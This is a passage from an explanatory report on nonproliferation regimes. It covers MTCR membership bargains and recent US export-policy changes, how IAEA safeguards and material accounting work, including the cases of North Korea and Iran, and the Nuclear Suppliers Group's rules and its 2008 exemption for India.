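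Brazil cared more about access to parts, because foreign export controls had delayed its satellite launcher. It created a civilian space agency in 1994, passed an export-control law in 1995 and joined the regime that October. The launcher still never put a satellite into orbit. Two launches failed, and an explosion on the pad killed 21 people in 2003. Technical and budget problems were partly to blame, so the failure does not prove that other members withheld help.

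Ukraine's entry looks most like a bargain. In 1998 the United States agreed to support its membership, open the way to nuclear trade and let it sell more commercial launches. In return, Ukraine gave up the turbine contract with Iran. Ukraine's rocket factories needed foreign customers, but many of those customers' satellites contained American parts and needed an American licence to be shipped to a launch site. Access to that market was probably decisive. The United States let Ukraine keep its Scuds, however, so it mainly gained a change in Ukraine's dealings with Iran.

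South Korea negotiated its terms with its ally, the United States. In 1979 it accepted a range limit of 180 km in return for American missile technology. In January 2001 the two governments raised the limit to 300 km with a 500 kg payload, and South Korea joined the regime two months later. It therefore entered with permission to build longer-range missiles than before. As North Korea's arsenal grew, the allies loosened the limits further and abolished them in 2021.

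India had already borne much of the harm of exclusion by the time it joined. After the 1992 sanctions, it developed its own version of the disputed engine, which flew successfully in 2014. Washington backed its application as part of a wider strategic partnership, which had already brought India an exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules. Italy reportedly held up admission in 2015 over an unrelated dispute about India's prosecution of two Italian marines. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017) suggests that India may have wanted legitimacy for the long-range missiles it already had, which seems a more likely motive than a need for technology.

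Access had the clearest effect on Ukraine and probably a substantial one on Brazil. CSIS credits the regime with raising the cost of missile programmes and helping to roll back "a few" of them. That is a fair reading of these cases, but it is harder to argue that the prospect of membership alone made any of the six give up a missile it still badly wanted.

### China's application

China did not have to give up missiles to qualify, because the NPT recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. The United States was concerned about China's exports instead. It sanctioned Chinese companies in 1991 over missile sales to Pakistan, and lifted the sanctions after China agreed in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines. It imposed new sanctions in 1993, and lifted them after China promised in 1994 not to export ground-to-ground missiles above the threshold.

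In November 2000 China made a broader promise not to help other countries develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and Washington agreed to resume work on licences for launching American satellites on Chinese rockets. Less than a year later Washington found another breach. OFAC's *Arms Export Control Act*, a copy of the statute kept by the US Treasury's sanctions office, records penalties from September 2001 against China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation and Pakistan's National Development Complex. Sanctions and the prospect of launch business could evidently extract promises from Beijing, but they were less successful at changing what Chinese companies did.

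China published its own missile control list in 2002 and applied for membership in 2004. The members discussed the application that October without reaching consensus. The United States doubted that China enforced its controls, but because the discussions are confidential, outsiders cannot know whether other members also objected. More than two decades later, NTI describes the application as under review.

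The sanctions law gave Washington another reason to hesitate. Had China become a member, the law would have exempted missile exports that Beijing authorised from sanctions, the usual American response to such sales. The United States could still have sanctioned companies that broke Chinese law, unless China took action against them to American satisfaction. Admission would have been easier if the regime could check a member's conduct, but the MTCR has no verification system, and members raise their doubts with one another bilaterally. Before admission, teams from four member states visit an applicant's capital, where they can examine its laws and licensing system but cannot establish how it will behave ten years later.

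China's incentive to join has probably weakened. It now builds advanced launchers without the members' help, and American law largely bars American satellites from Chinese rockets for reasons unrelated to membership.

### Does membership arm the entrant?

Some critics of enlargement feared that a state would join, buy rocket parts for its space programme and use them in missiles. The MTCR addresses this risk through the principle that membership gives no right to another member's technology. Members have also agreed to obtain written assurances about how the buyer will use an item and, where possible and necessary, permission to inspect it after delivery.

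American practice largely supports this. *US to update its MTCR export control policies for India* (Deccan Herald, 2024) reports that in December 2024, eight years after India joined, a senior White House official was still promising to remove barriers to commercial space cooperation with it. CSIS argues that American refusals spurred drone and missile industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel. Turkey and South Korea were members for much of that time.

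The critics have a better case for other suppliers. The BrahMos, a cruise missile that India builds with Russia, had an official range of 290 km, just under the regime's limit. Within months of India's admission, the two governments agreed to extend the range. Admission seems to have made the longer range politically easier, and it removed the risk of American missile sanctions on Russian suppliers, although it made no difference under the guidelines.

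Membership also does not limit what a state builds for itself, because the guidelines cover only exports. Since joining, South Korea has developed missiles far above the threshold, with American consent. A state that gave up its missiles to gain entry could build them again without breaking regime rules, though this might damage its relations with the United States.

### Looser American rules since 2025

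The United States has recently made membership less important for access to its missile technology. Under a memorandum that President Biden signed in January 2025, officials may approve exports of some Category I missiles, drones and launchers to "certain partners with strong export control systems", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). Launch programmes outside the regime can now receive help case by case. The memorandum kept the ban on exporting complete production facilities and the general refusal to support non-members' own Category I military missiles. Van Diepen interprets the memorandum as ending the traditional American ban on Category I exports to non-members.

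The changes for drones go further. In 2020 the first Trump administration removed the presumption of denial for drones that fly slower than 800 km per hour. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft, which the regime does not cover. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that this would clear the way for Saudi Arabia, which is not a member of the regime, to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. The same report noted that the United States had not been giving or selling large drones to Ukraine, a member since 1998, for fear that Russia might capture the technology.

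A state that wants American launch technology or drones has less reason to join the regime now than in 1993, but it still has reason to run strong export controls because the 2025 memorandum makes them a condition of access. The adherent in the earlier example was in a similar position.

Van Diepen warns that other suppliers will claim the same discretion and use it to help their own friends, especially with rockets they describe as space launchers. CSIS answers that refusing sales has mainly helped competitors such as China, which sells drones without the restrictions Washington attaches. CSIS has the stronger argument on drones, because buyers have many other suppliers. Far fewer countries can supply the stages and engines of a large rocket, so refusing to sell those may still deny a buyer something it cannot easily get elsewhere.

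The regime has changed little, and in late 2026 it still had 35 members, India being the most recent. Russia and Ukraine both belong, and SIPRI (2022) called Russia's invasion the most serious of several geopolitical shocks to the members' consensus. The United States has continued to change its own policy without the other members. *The National Space Transportation Policy* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 20 August, gave the State and Commerce departments 120 days, until 18 December, to update export controls so that companies can sell more launch technology to "allies and partners", who need not be members of the regime. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, a commentary by a former White House space official, cautions that earlier policy changes had largely failed to reach the detailed regulations that companies must follow.

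## Nuclear safeguards: what states declare and what inspectors check

Unlike the MTCR, the NPT has a verification system. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find on site. The system is good at tracking declared material but weaker at finding hidden material. If a state stops cooperating, the IAEA can report it but cannot force it to comply.

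### The treaty's bargain

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts full-scope safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in the country. In return, these parties keep the right to develop peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members, above all the five, to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

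The safeguards obligation is more precise than the disarmament obligation in Article VI. A state without nuclear weapons has 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring a safeguards agreement into force, and the agreement sets out in detail what the state must report. Article VI has no deadline, and nobody has the authority to check progress. Even so, most states had good reasons to accept these terms. Inspections reassure each government about its neighbours, and most suppliers will not sell a reactor to a state that refuses full-scope safeguards.

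### From the first inventory to the annual conclusion

The state first submits an initial report listing all its nuclear material, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. Inspectors check the list against plant records and their own measurements. This is hardest in a country that has run nuclear plants for years, because the inspectors have to work out how much material the plants could have produced. South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, and the IAEA was still comparing the country's inventory with old production records in 1993, when the government admitted that it had built six bombs and dismantled them.

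From then on, the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material. It divides each facility into "material balance areas", records what material enters and leaves each one, and reports the changes to the IAEA every month. About once a year, the operator measures all the nuclear material in the area and the state sends the IAEA a balance.

The state must also supply design information, meaning plans that show how material moves through a facility and where someone could remove it. The original rule let governments wait until 180 days before the facility received nuclear material. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked for the plans as soon as a government decides to build.

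Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. An intact seal indicates that nobody has opened a container since an inspector last measured its contents, so the inspector does not have to measure them again. Cameras record the places material would have to pass through. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

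During an inspection, officials compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count containers, check seals and measure a random selection of items. They can't measure every item, but a sample is likely to reveal tampering if many items are affected. If someone has emptied 20 of the 200 cans in a store, an inspector who opens 28 at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one empty. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

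The IAEA uses each state's accounts, its own inspections and other evidence, such as satellite images, to draw a conclusion about that state. It publishes the results in its annual Safeguards Statement.

### How much material matters, and how soon

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time for other states to respond. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Critics consider the plutonium figure too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg and later designs can use less.

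The unit makes stocks of different purity comparable. Before the attacks of June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities, which is why news reports say that Iran had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the material further. The world's safeguarded material comes to about 250,000 significant quantities, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*. (A similar unit for AI chips would require agreement on how many chips add up to a dangerous capability.)

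The time allowed for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA's target is one month for unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which a state could convert in weeks. The target is three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, which a state would first have to separate, and a year for natural and low-enriched uranium, which it would have to enrich.

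### A material balance with numbers

The annual balance yields a figure called "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 600 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 780 kg. It should have 620 kg left. The operator measures 617 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for.

A gap of 3 kg can arise without theft, because all four quantities are measurements and some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters. If each measurement has a standard error of 2 kg and the errors are independent, the standard error of the result is √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 kg, so measurement error alone could explain the gap.

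Suppose inspectors raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds three standard errors, or 12 kg, and someone removes exactly 8 kg, one significant quantity. The gap will be 8 kg on average, so there is only about a 16 per cent chance that measurement errors will add the more than 4 kg needed to trigger the alarm. Lowering the threshold to 8 kg would catch half of such thefts, but about one in 44 balances with no material missing would also trigger the alarm.

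This problem is worse at larger plants. If a plant handled ten times as much plutonium with the same percentage accuracy, the standard error would be 40 kg, or five significant quantities. The IAEA therefore asks large plants to take material balances more often and over smaller areas, and relies more on cameras and continuous monitoring.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Better accounting of declared material would not have exposed the secret enrichment programme that Iraq was building during the 1980s. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the fuel in place. Part of the secret programme was in other buildings on the same site, but under the standard agreement, routine inspections covered only agreed points in declared facilities. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, though it had little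 information to base a request on.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and within months they uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, helped by a defector and foreign intelligence. They also learned that the war had interrupted a plan, made after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, to seize the highly enriched uranium in its safeguarded fuel and quickly build a bomb before inspectors could raise the alarm.

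The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that states can add to their safeguards agreements. A state that does so must also declare:

- uranium mines, and fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material;
- the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised nuclear equipment;
- every building on a nuclear site and its use;
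- its plans for nuclear development over the next ten years.

Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection. They can also visit other locations to resolve questions about the declarations, and swab surfaces for particles of nuclear material. The state can cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect commercial or military secrets, provided the inspectors can still settle the question they came to resolve.

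This access can reveal activities that a state never declared. The IAEA told its board in June 2025 that it had visited three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020, at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at each. But the Protocol is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003, applied it for a time without ratifying it, and stopped applying it in February 2021.

### What the IAEA could conclude for 2025

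The latest Safeguards Statement covers 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive safeguards agreements, the standard type. Of those 182, 138 also had an Additional Protocol in force. The figures below come from *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a summary of the statement by the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad.

| States | Number | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
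| Comprehensive agreement and Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement, no Protocol | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption | 11 | None |
| Iran | 1 | Separate finding |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful use |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material at selected facilities remained in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

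The IAEA could therefore say of fewer than half of the 190 states that it had found no sign of hidden material or activities. The lack of this finding is not grounds for suspecting the others, because the evaluation takes years and many of them have little nuclear industry.

The 11 states with the outdated exemption have an early version of the "small quantities protocol", which suspends most safeguards procedures for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that this version was a weakness in the system, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions for states that keep it. Three more parties to the NPT had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2025. According to the EU (2026), Guinea and Somalia have since brought agreements into force, each with an Additional Protocol. That should leave only one party without an agreement.

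### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. In its initial report, it said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's laboratory analysis pointed to several occasions over several years, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation work. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

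Article X allows a party to withdraw from the treaty if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons, but nobody has to accept them. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it a day before it ran out. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993.

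Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, but other governments could not agree on an effective response. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test, and those sanctions did not make it give up its weapons. Inspectors have not worked in the country since 2009, and the IAEA could draw no conclusion about it for 2025, according to Sada El-Balad's *سلاح نووي خارج السيطرة*.

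### Iran and the limits of reporting

Wasil and colleagues recount that an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed secret Iranian nuclear work in 2002. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not. Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in a 2015 deal that lifted the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later began exceeding its limits. But the basic safeguards agreement still applied, so inspectors kept measuring the declared uranium, and the IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium closely until June 2025.

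On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained the uranium particles at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. They have since returned to some undamaged sites, mainly the Bushehr power station, but Iran has not let them into the bombed ones. A second war began with American and Israeli strikes in February 2026. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of the highly enriched uranium remains at one site, but it cannot verify this. Its own standard is to check such material monthly, so by mid-November 2026 it had missed about 17 checks.

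Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute requires the board to report non-compliance. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article, notes that the board put off the report on Iran three times. The board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto Security Council sanctions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore considers action by the Council unlikely. The Council did hear from Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, on 27 October. Russia and China voted against putting the subject on the agenda, but they were outvoted and could not veto a procedural decision.

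The earlier UN sanctions had already returned in September 2025, under a clause of the 2015 arrangements that did not require a vote Russia or China could veto. Both countries deny that the sanctions are valid. The committee that should oversee them has no chair or panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Enforcement therefore depends largely on which governments choose to apply the sanctions.

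Israel and the United States used force without the Council's authorisation. The attacks badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, and in October Grossi said remote monitoring had shown no sign of rebuilding (Arab News, *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). But the IAEA no longer knows where all the material is, and the highly enriched uranium is the part of the programme closest to a weapon. It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared just before the first attack, or whether the plant contains nuclear material.

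Iran has a security argument for keeping inspectors out. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), Iran's deputy foreign minister said on 15 November that the IAEA's request was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. He ruled out access until the war definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met. Iran has also refused to discuss inspections while the United States threatens new strikes, and has asked the IAEA to keep its work confidential, according to The Insider's *AP*, a Russian summary of an Associated Press report. An inspector's account of a bombed plant could help someone planning another attack. But secrecy would help Iran hide uranium, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose matters more. Grossi maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations unilaterally.

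Iran was still a party to the NPT in late November 2026. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026). Parliament has withdrawal bills ready in case the leadership decides to leave. But the foreign ministry said no such decision had been made and Iran would meet its obligations while it remained a party, according to *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* (2026) in the Russian magazine Профиль.

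Supporters of withdrawal argue that the treaty did not protect Iran from sanctions or bombing. A spokesman for parliament's security committee called continued membership "meaningless", according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. But an Iranian legislator cited in Khatiri's *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) warned that leaving could look like a move towards nuclear weapons and help other countries act against Iran. Membership also supports Iran's claim to a right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. These benefits may be enough to keep Iran in the treaty but not to persuade it to reopen the bombed sites.

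### Unequal obligations and the 2026 review conference

Iranian critics also object that the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but denies them to everyone else. Many governments that oppose an Iranian bomb share this complaint. The five accept safeguards only voluntarily, at facilities they choose, and can withdraw material from safeguards. In 1995 the other parties agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, giving up the chance to make its renewal depend on disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

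The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. The last draft retained one disputed line stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States accused Iran of holding the conference hostage, while the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributed the breakdown to American insistence on mentioning Iran's programme.

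The negotiators had already weakened the text on disarmament by dropping a call for a successor to New START, criticism of the expansion and modernisation of arsenals, and the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not entitle the five powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure to both the war and the five powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. The failure does not change any state's legal obligations, and the next conference is due in 2031.

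Defenders of the treaty reply that states without nuclear weapons benefit from one another's restraint, whatever the five nuclear-weapon states do, because each gains some assurance that its neighbours are not building a bomb. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation while acknowledging how slowly disarmament has gone. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Besides the treaty, American security guarantees, cost and domestic politics also held states back.

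This is a good argument for keeping the treaty, but a weaker one for accepting more duties while the five recognized nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. Brazil has long resisted the Additional Protocol, partly for this reason and partly to protect its centrifuge designs. Egypt objects to accepting more duties while Israel remains outside the treaty.

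## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: no supply without safeguards, and the exception for India

The IAEA can inspect only what a state has agreed to open. Since 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) have pressed states to open more by refusing to sell reactors and fuel to any state without full-scope safeguards, except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In 2008 they made an exception for India, whose 1974 nuclear test had prompted them to form the group.

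### The 1974 test

India made the plutonium for its test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, using heavy water from the United States. It had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its word. It had never joined the NPT, so the test did not break the treaty.

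The suppliers therefore needed a more precise promise from buyers. They also needed a forum that included France, a major exporter that did not take part in the Zangger Committee because it stayed out of the NPT until 1992. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* dates the first meeting to November 1975, when seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, met in London. In January 1978 governments from both sides of the Cold War sent the IAEA agreed guidelines, which the agency published as *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978).

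The group then held no regular meetings until 1991. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) uses newly released archives to argue that it became a working regime only in the 1990s, and traces the delay to France. The early guidelines also left a large gap because they required safeguards only on what a supplier exported and what the buyer produced with it. A buyer could still run other plants without inspection.

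Iraq exposed another gap by buying unlisted dual-use goods and using them to make the nuclear equipment that suppliers would not sell it. In 1992 the members adopted a second set of guidelines, covering dual-use items, and began notifying each other when they denied an export.

### What a buyer must accept

The main guidelines apply to a "trigger list" of nuclear goods, so called because exporting them triggers safeguards. The list covers reactors and their fuel, plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, heavy water, and specially designed parts. Small shipments are exempt, such as those totaling less than 500 kg of natural uranium to one country in a year.

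Before a sale, the buyer's government must formally rule out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device. This wording covers explosions of every kind, so a buyer could not repeat India's 1974 defence. The buyer must also protect the goods against theft.

The buyer must also promise that if it passes on the goods, or sells listed items made with their help, the next recipient will give the same assurances. For the most sensitive goods, the original supplier must consent as well. Suppose state A sells enrichment technology to state B, which uses it to build a plant of its own design and then offers a similar plant to state C. B needs A's permission, even though A made none of the equipment that C would receive.

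Some suppliers had required full-scope safeguards before the group did in 1992. Nonpro Archive's *Page 4 from FCO 177-96* (2023), a summary of British government notes from the early 1990s, names Britain, France, Belgium and Switzerland, and records the need for a common policy among all the suppliers. A supplier that alone insists on full-scope safeguards can lose the sale to one that does not, so each had an interest in binding the others.

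The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) sets out the rule's exceptions in full. A supplier may sell to a state without full-scope safeguards if the goods are essential for the safe operation of an existing plant. The rule also does not apply to agreements made on or before 3 April 1992. For a government that adopted the guidelines later, it applies only to agreements made after adoption. China joined in 2004 and has relied on this last provision in its sales to Pakistan.

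A buyer that meets every condition still has no right to the goods. Under a principle adopted in 1994, the supplier must also be satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Supply can also stop later. If the IAEA's board finds a state in non-compliance, as it did with Iran in June 2025, the guidelines call for the group to hold a special meeting within a month. Each government or the Security Council decides whether to suspend exports.

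### Stricter terms for enrichment and reprocessing

Enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, can both serve a weapons programme. Until 2011, the main rule in the guidelines was that suppliers should show restraint in selling them. The members then agreed on minimum conditions for buyers. The buyer must be a party to the NPT in full compliance with it and must not be under IAEA investigation for a serious breach of safeguards. It must also apply the NSG's guidelines to its own exports.

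A supplier of enrichment plants should also seek a binding promise that the buyer will not use them to enrich uranium above 20 per cent. With established technology, it should supply the equipment in a form that the buyer cannot copy. There was good reason to worry about copying. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan obtained centrifuge technology while working for a subcontractor of a European enrichment company, took it to Pakistan and later ran a network that sold it abroad.

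The members disagreed over whether a buyer must also have an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Argentina and Brazil objected, since neither had one. They already inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency, set up in 1991, that works with the IAEA. Under the final text, a buyer should have a protocol or, "pending this", suitable safeguards that include a regional system of accounting and control. The text sets no deadline for replacing the regional system with a protocol. The alternative describes Argentina and Brazil's arrangement without naming them, and it fits few, if any, other states that lack a protocol.

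These rules have changed little since. Speaking on behalf of the group's chair, Tropepi (2026) reports in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that a 2024 review of enrichment technology found no need to revise the arrangements for new enrichment methods. The IAEA published the latest edition of the guidelines in April 2026.

### What membership adds

The members take several factors into account when a government applies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* lists five:

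- whether it can supply goods on the group's lists, including goods in transit;
- whether it follows the guidelines;
- whether it has legally based export controls that put them into effect;
- whether it belongs to the NPT, a treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone or an equivalent agreement, complies with it fully and, as appropriate, has full-scope safeguards;
- whether it supports international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them.

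Argentina joined the group in 1994 and Brazil in 1996, both before joining the NPT. Both had, however, accepted full-scope safeguards and joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. Their cases show that NPT membership is not essential, but they are limited precedents for India, which has nuclear weapons and does not accept full-scope safeguards.

A country can buy nuclear goods from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group without joining it. South Korea built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia is building four in Egypt. Neither buyer is a member, but both have full-scope safeguards. According to the group, members that import nuclear goods must give the same assurances as non-members. A non-member can also adopt the group's guidelines by writing to the IAEA's director general.

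Members gain a veto over future rules, so Argentina and Brazil could insist on an alternative to the Additional Protocol. India, which was not a member, could not stop the group from allowing enrichment and reprocessing sales only to parties to the NPT. India objected to this condition, which took away part of what it thought it had won in 2008.

### India's years of exclusion

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 test, leaving India to finish a half-built reactor alone. The United States had supplied two reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, but stopped supplying their fuel after a 1978 American law required buyers to accept full-scope safeguards. France took over the fuel supply, followed later by China and Russia. The NSG's 1992 rule barred most new sales. Russia could still build two large reactors at Kudankulam, in southern India, because the Soviet Union had agreed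 to supply them in 1988.

India would not give up its weapons to regain access. It developed its own reactors from the Canadian design, which uses natural uranium and so needs no enrichment plant. But it did not mine enough uranium to keep them running. In the financial year 2008–09, its nuclear power stations produced only about half their full-power output, mainly because of fuel shortages.

Exclusion had therefore made India's nuclear power programme smaller and less productive, but in 34 years it had not brought India into the NPT, and India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

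### The exemption of September 2008

The United States and India announced in July 2005 that they would resume civil nuclear trade. President George W. Bush's administration wanted India as a strategic partner, partly to balance China. For trade to resume, Congress had to change American law and the NSG had to make an exception to its rule.

The text that the IAEA (2008) circulated lists the steps India had taken or promised:

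- to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and declare the civilian ones to the IAEA;
- to place those civilian facilities under safeguards;
- to sign an Additional Protocol covering them;
- not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lack it;
- to maintain effective national export controls;
- to bring its control lists into line with the NSG's and follow the group's guidelines;
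- to continue its moratorium on nuclear testing and work towards a treaty ending the production of material for bombs.

Some of these promises required little change from India. It had observed the testing moratorium since 1998, and none of the seven steps required it to stop making weapons. Its Additional Protocol, in force since 2014, is much narrower than the model that other states accept.

In return, members could sell India trigger-list and dual-use goods for its safeguarded civilian facilities. They agreed to tell one another at each annual meeting about the trigger-list sales they had approved. Enrichment and reprocessing technology stayed under the group's special restrictions.

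Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted tougher terms, such as an automatic end to trade if India conducted another nuclear test. India would not accept that. On 5 September it publicly restated its commitments, and American officials pressed the holdouts to agree. The next day, the members adopted the American proposal by consensus, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). Under the text, the members will consult if India tests and may, but need not, end supplies.

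### More fuel, but few foreign reactors

France, Russia and Kazakhstan soon agreed to sell India uranium. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium for the 1974 test, began deliveries in 2015. India's reactors were running at about 80 per cent of capacity by 2012. Their output rose from about 15 terawatt-hours in 2008–09 to nearly 38 in 2014–15. New reactors and new Indian mines account for part of the increase, but the fleet had been short of uranium and could hardly have recovered so quickly without imports.

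The exemption has done much less for reactor sales. *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (ETV Bharat, 2026) gives India's nuclear capacity as 8.78 gigawatts, roughly double its 2008 level. But the only foreign reactors completed in India between 2008 and June 2026 were the two at Kudankulam, which Russia could have supplied without the exemption. Russia is building four more there. ETV Bharat attributes the absence of other foreign companies to a 2010 Indian law that exposed equipment suppliers to heavy claims after an accident. India has since eased that law, and American companies have renewed their interest.

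### China's reactors in Pakistan

Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, has no exemption from the NSG's rule, but it has bought six power reactors from China, four at Chashma and two at Karachi, with a combined capacity of about 3.5 gigawatts. Five of them started up after 2008, and work on a seventh reactor began at the end of 2024. The IAEA applies safeguards to these reactors individually, while Pakistan's military plants remain closed to inspectors.

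China agreed to build the first two Chashma reactors before it joined the NSG, so the guidelines clearly allowed them. China argues that its earlier nuclear agreement with Pakistan also covers the later reactors. The United States disputed this when China announced the third and fourth. The guidelines exempt agreements made before a government adopted them, but do not specify whether a broad agreement can cover a reactor ordered years later. China's interpretation would let an old agreement justify new sales indefinitely, which seems to defeat the purpose of the rule.

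China had a veto, so the other members could not overrule it. As a result, Pakistan has received more foreign reactors since 2008 than India has, all of them from China.

### Was the exemption worth it?

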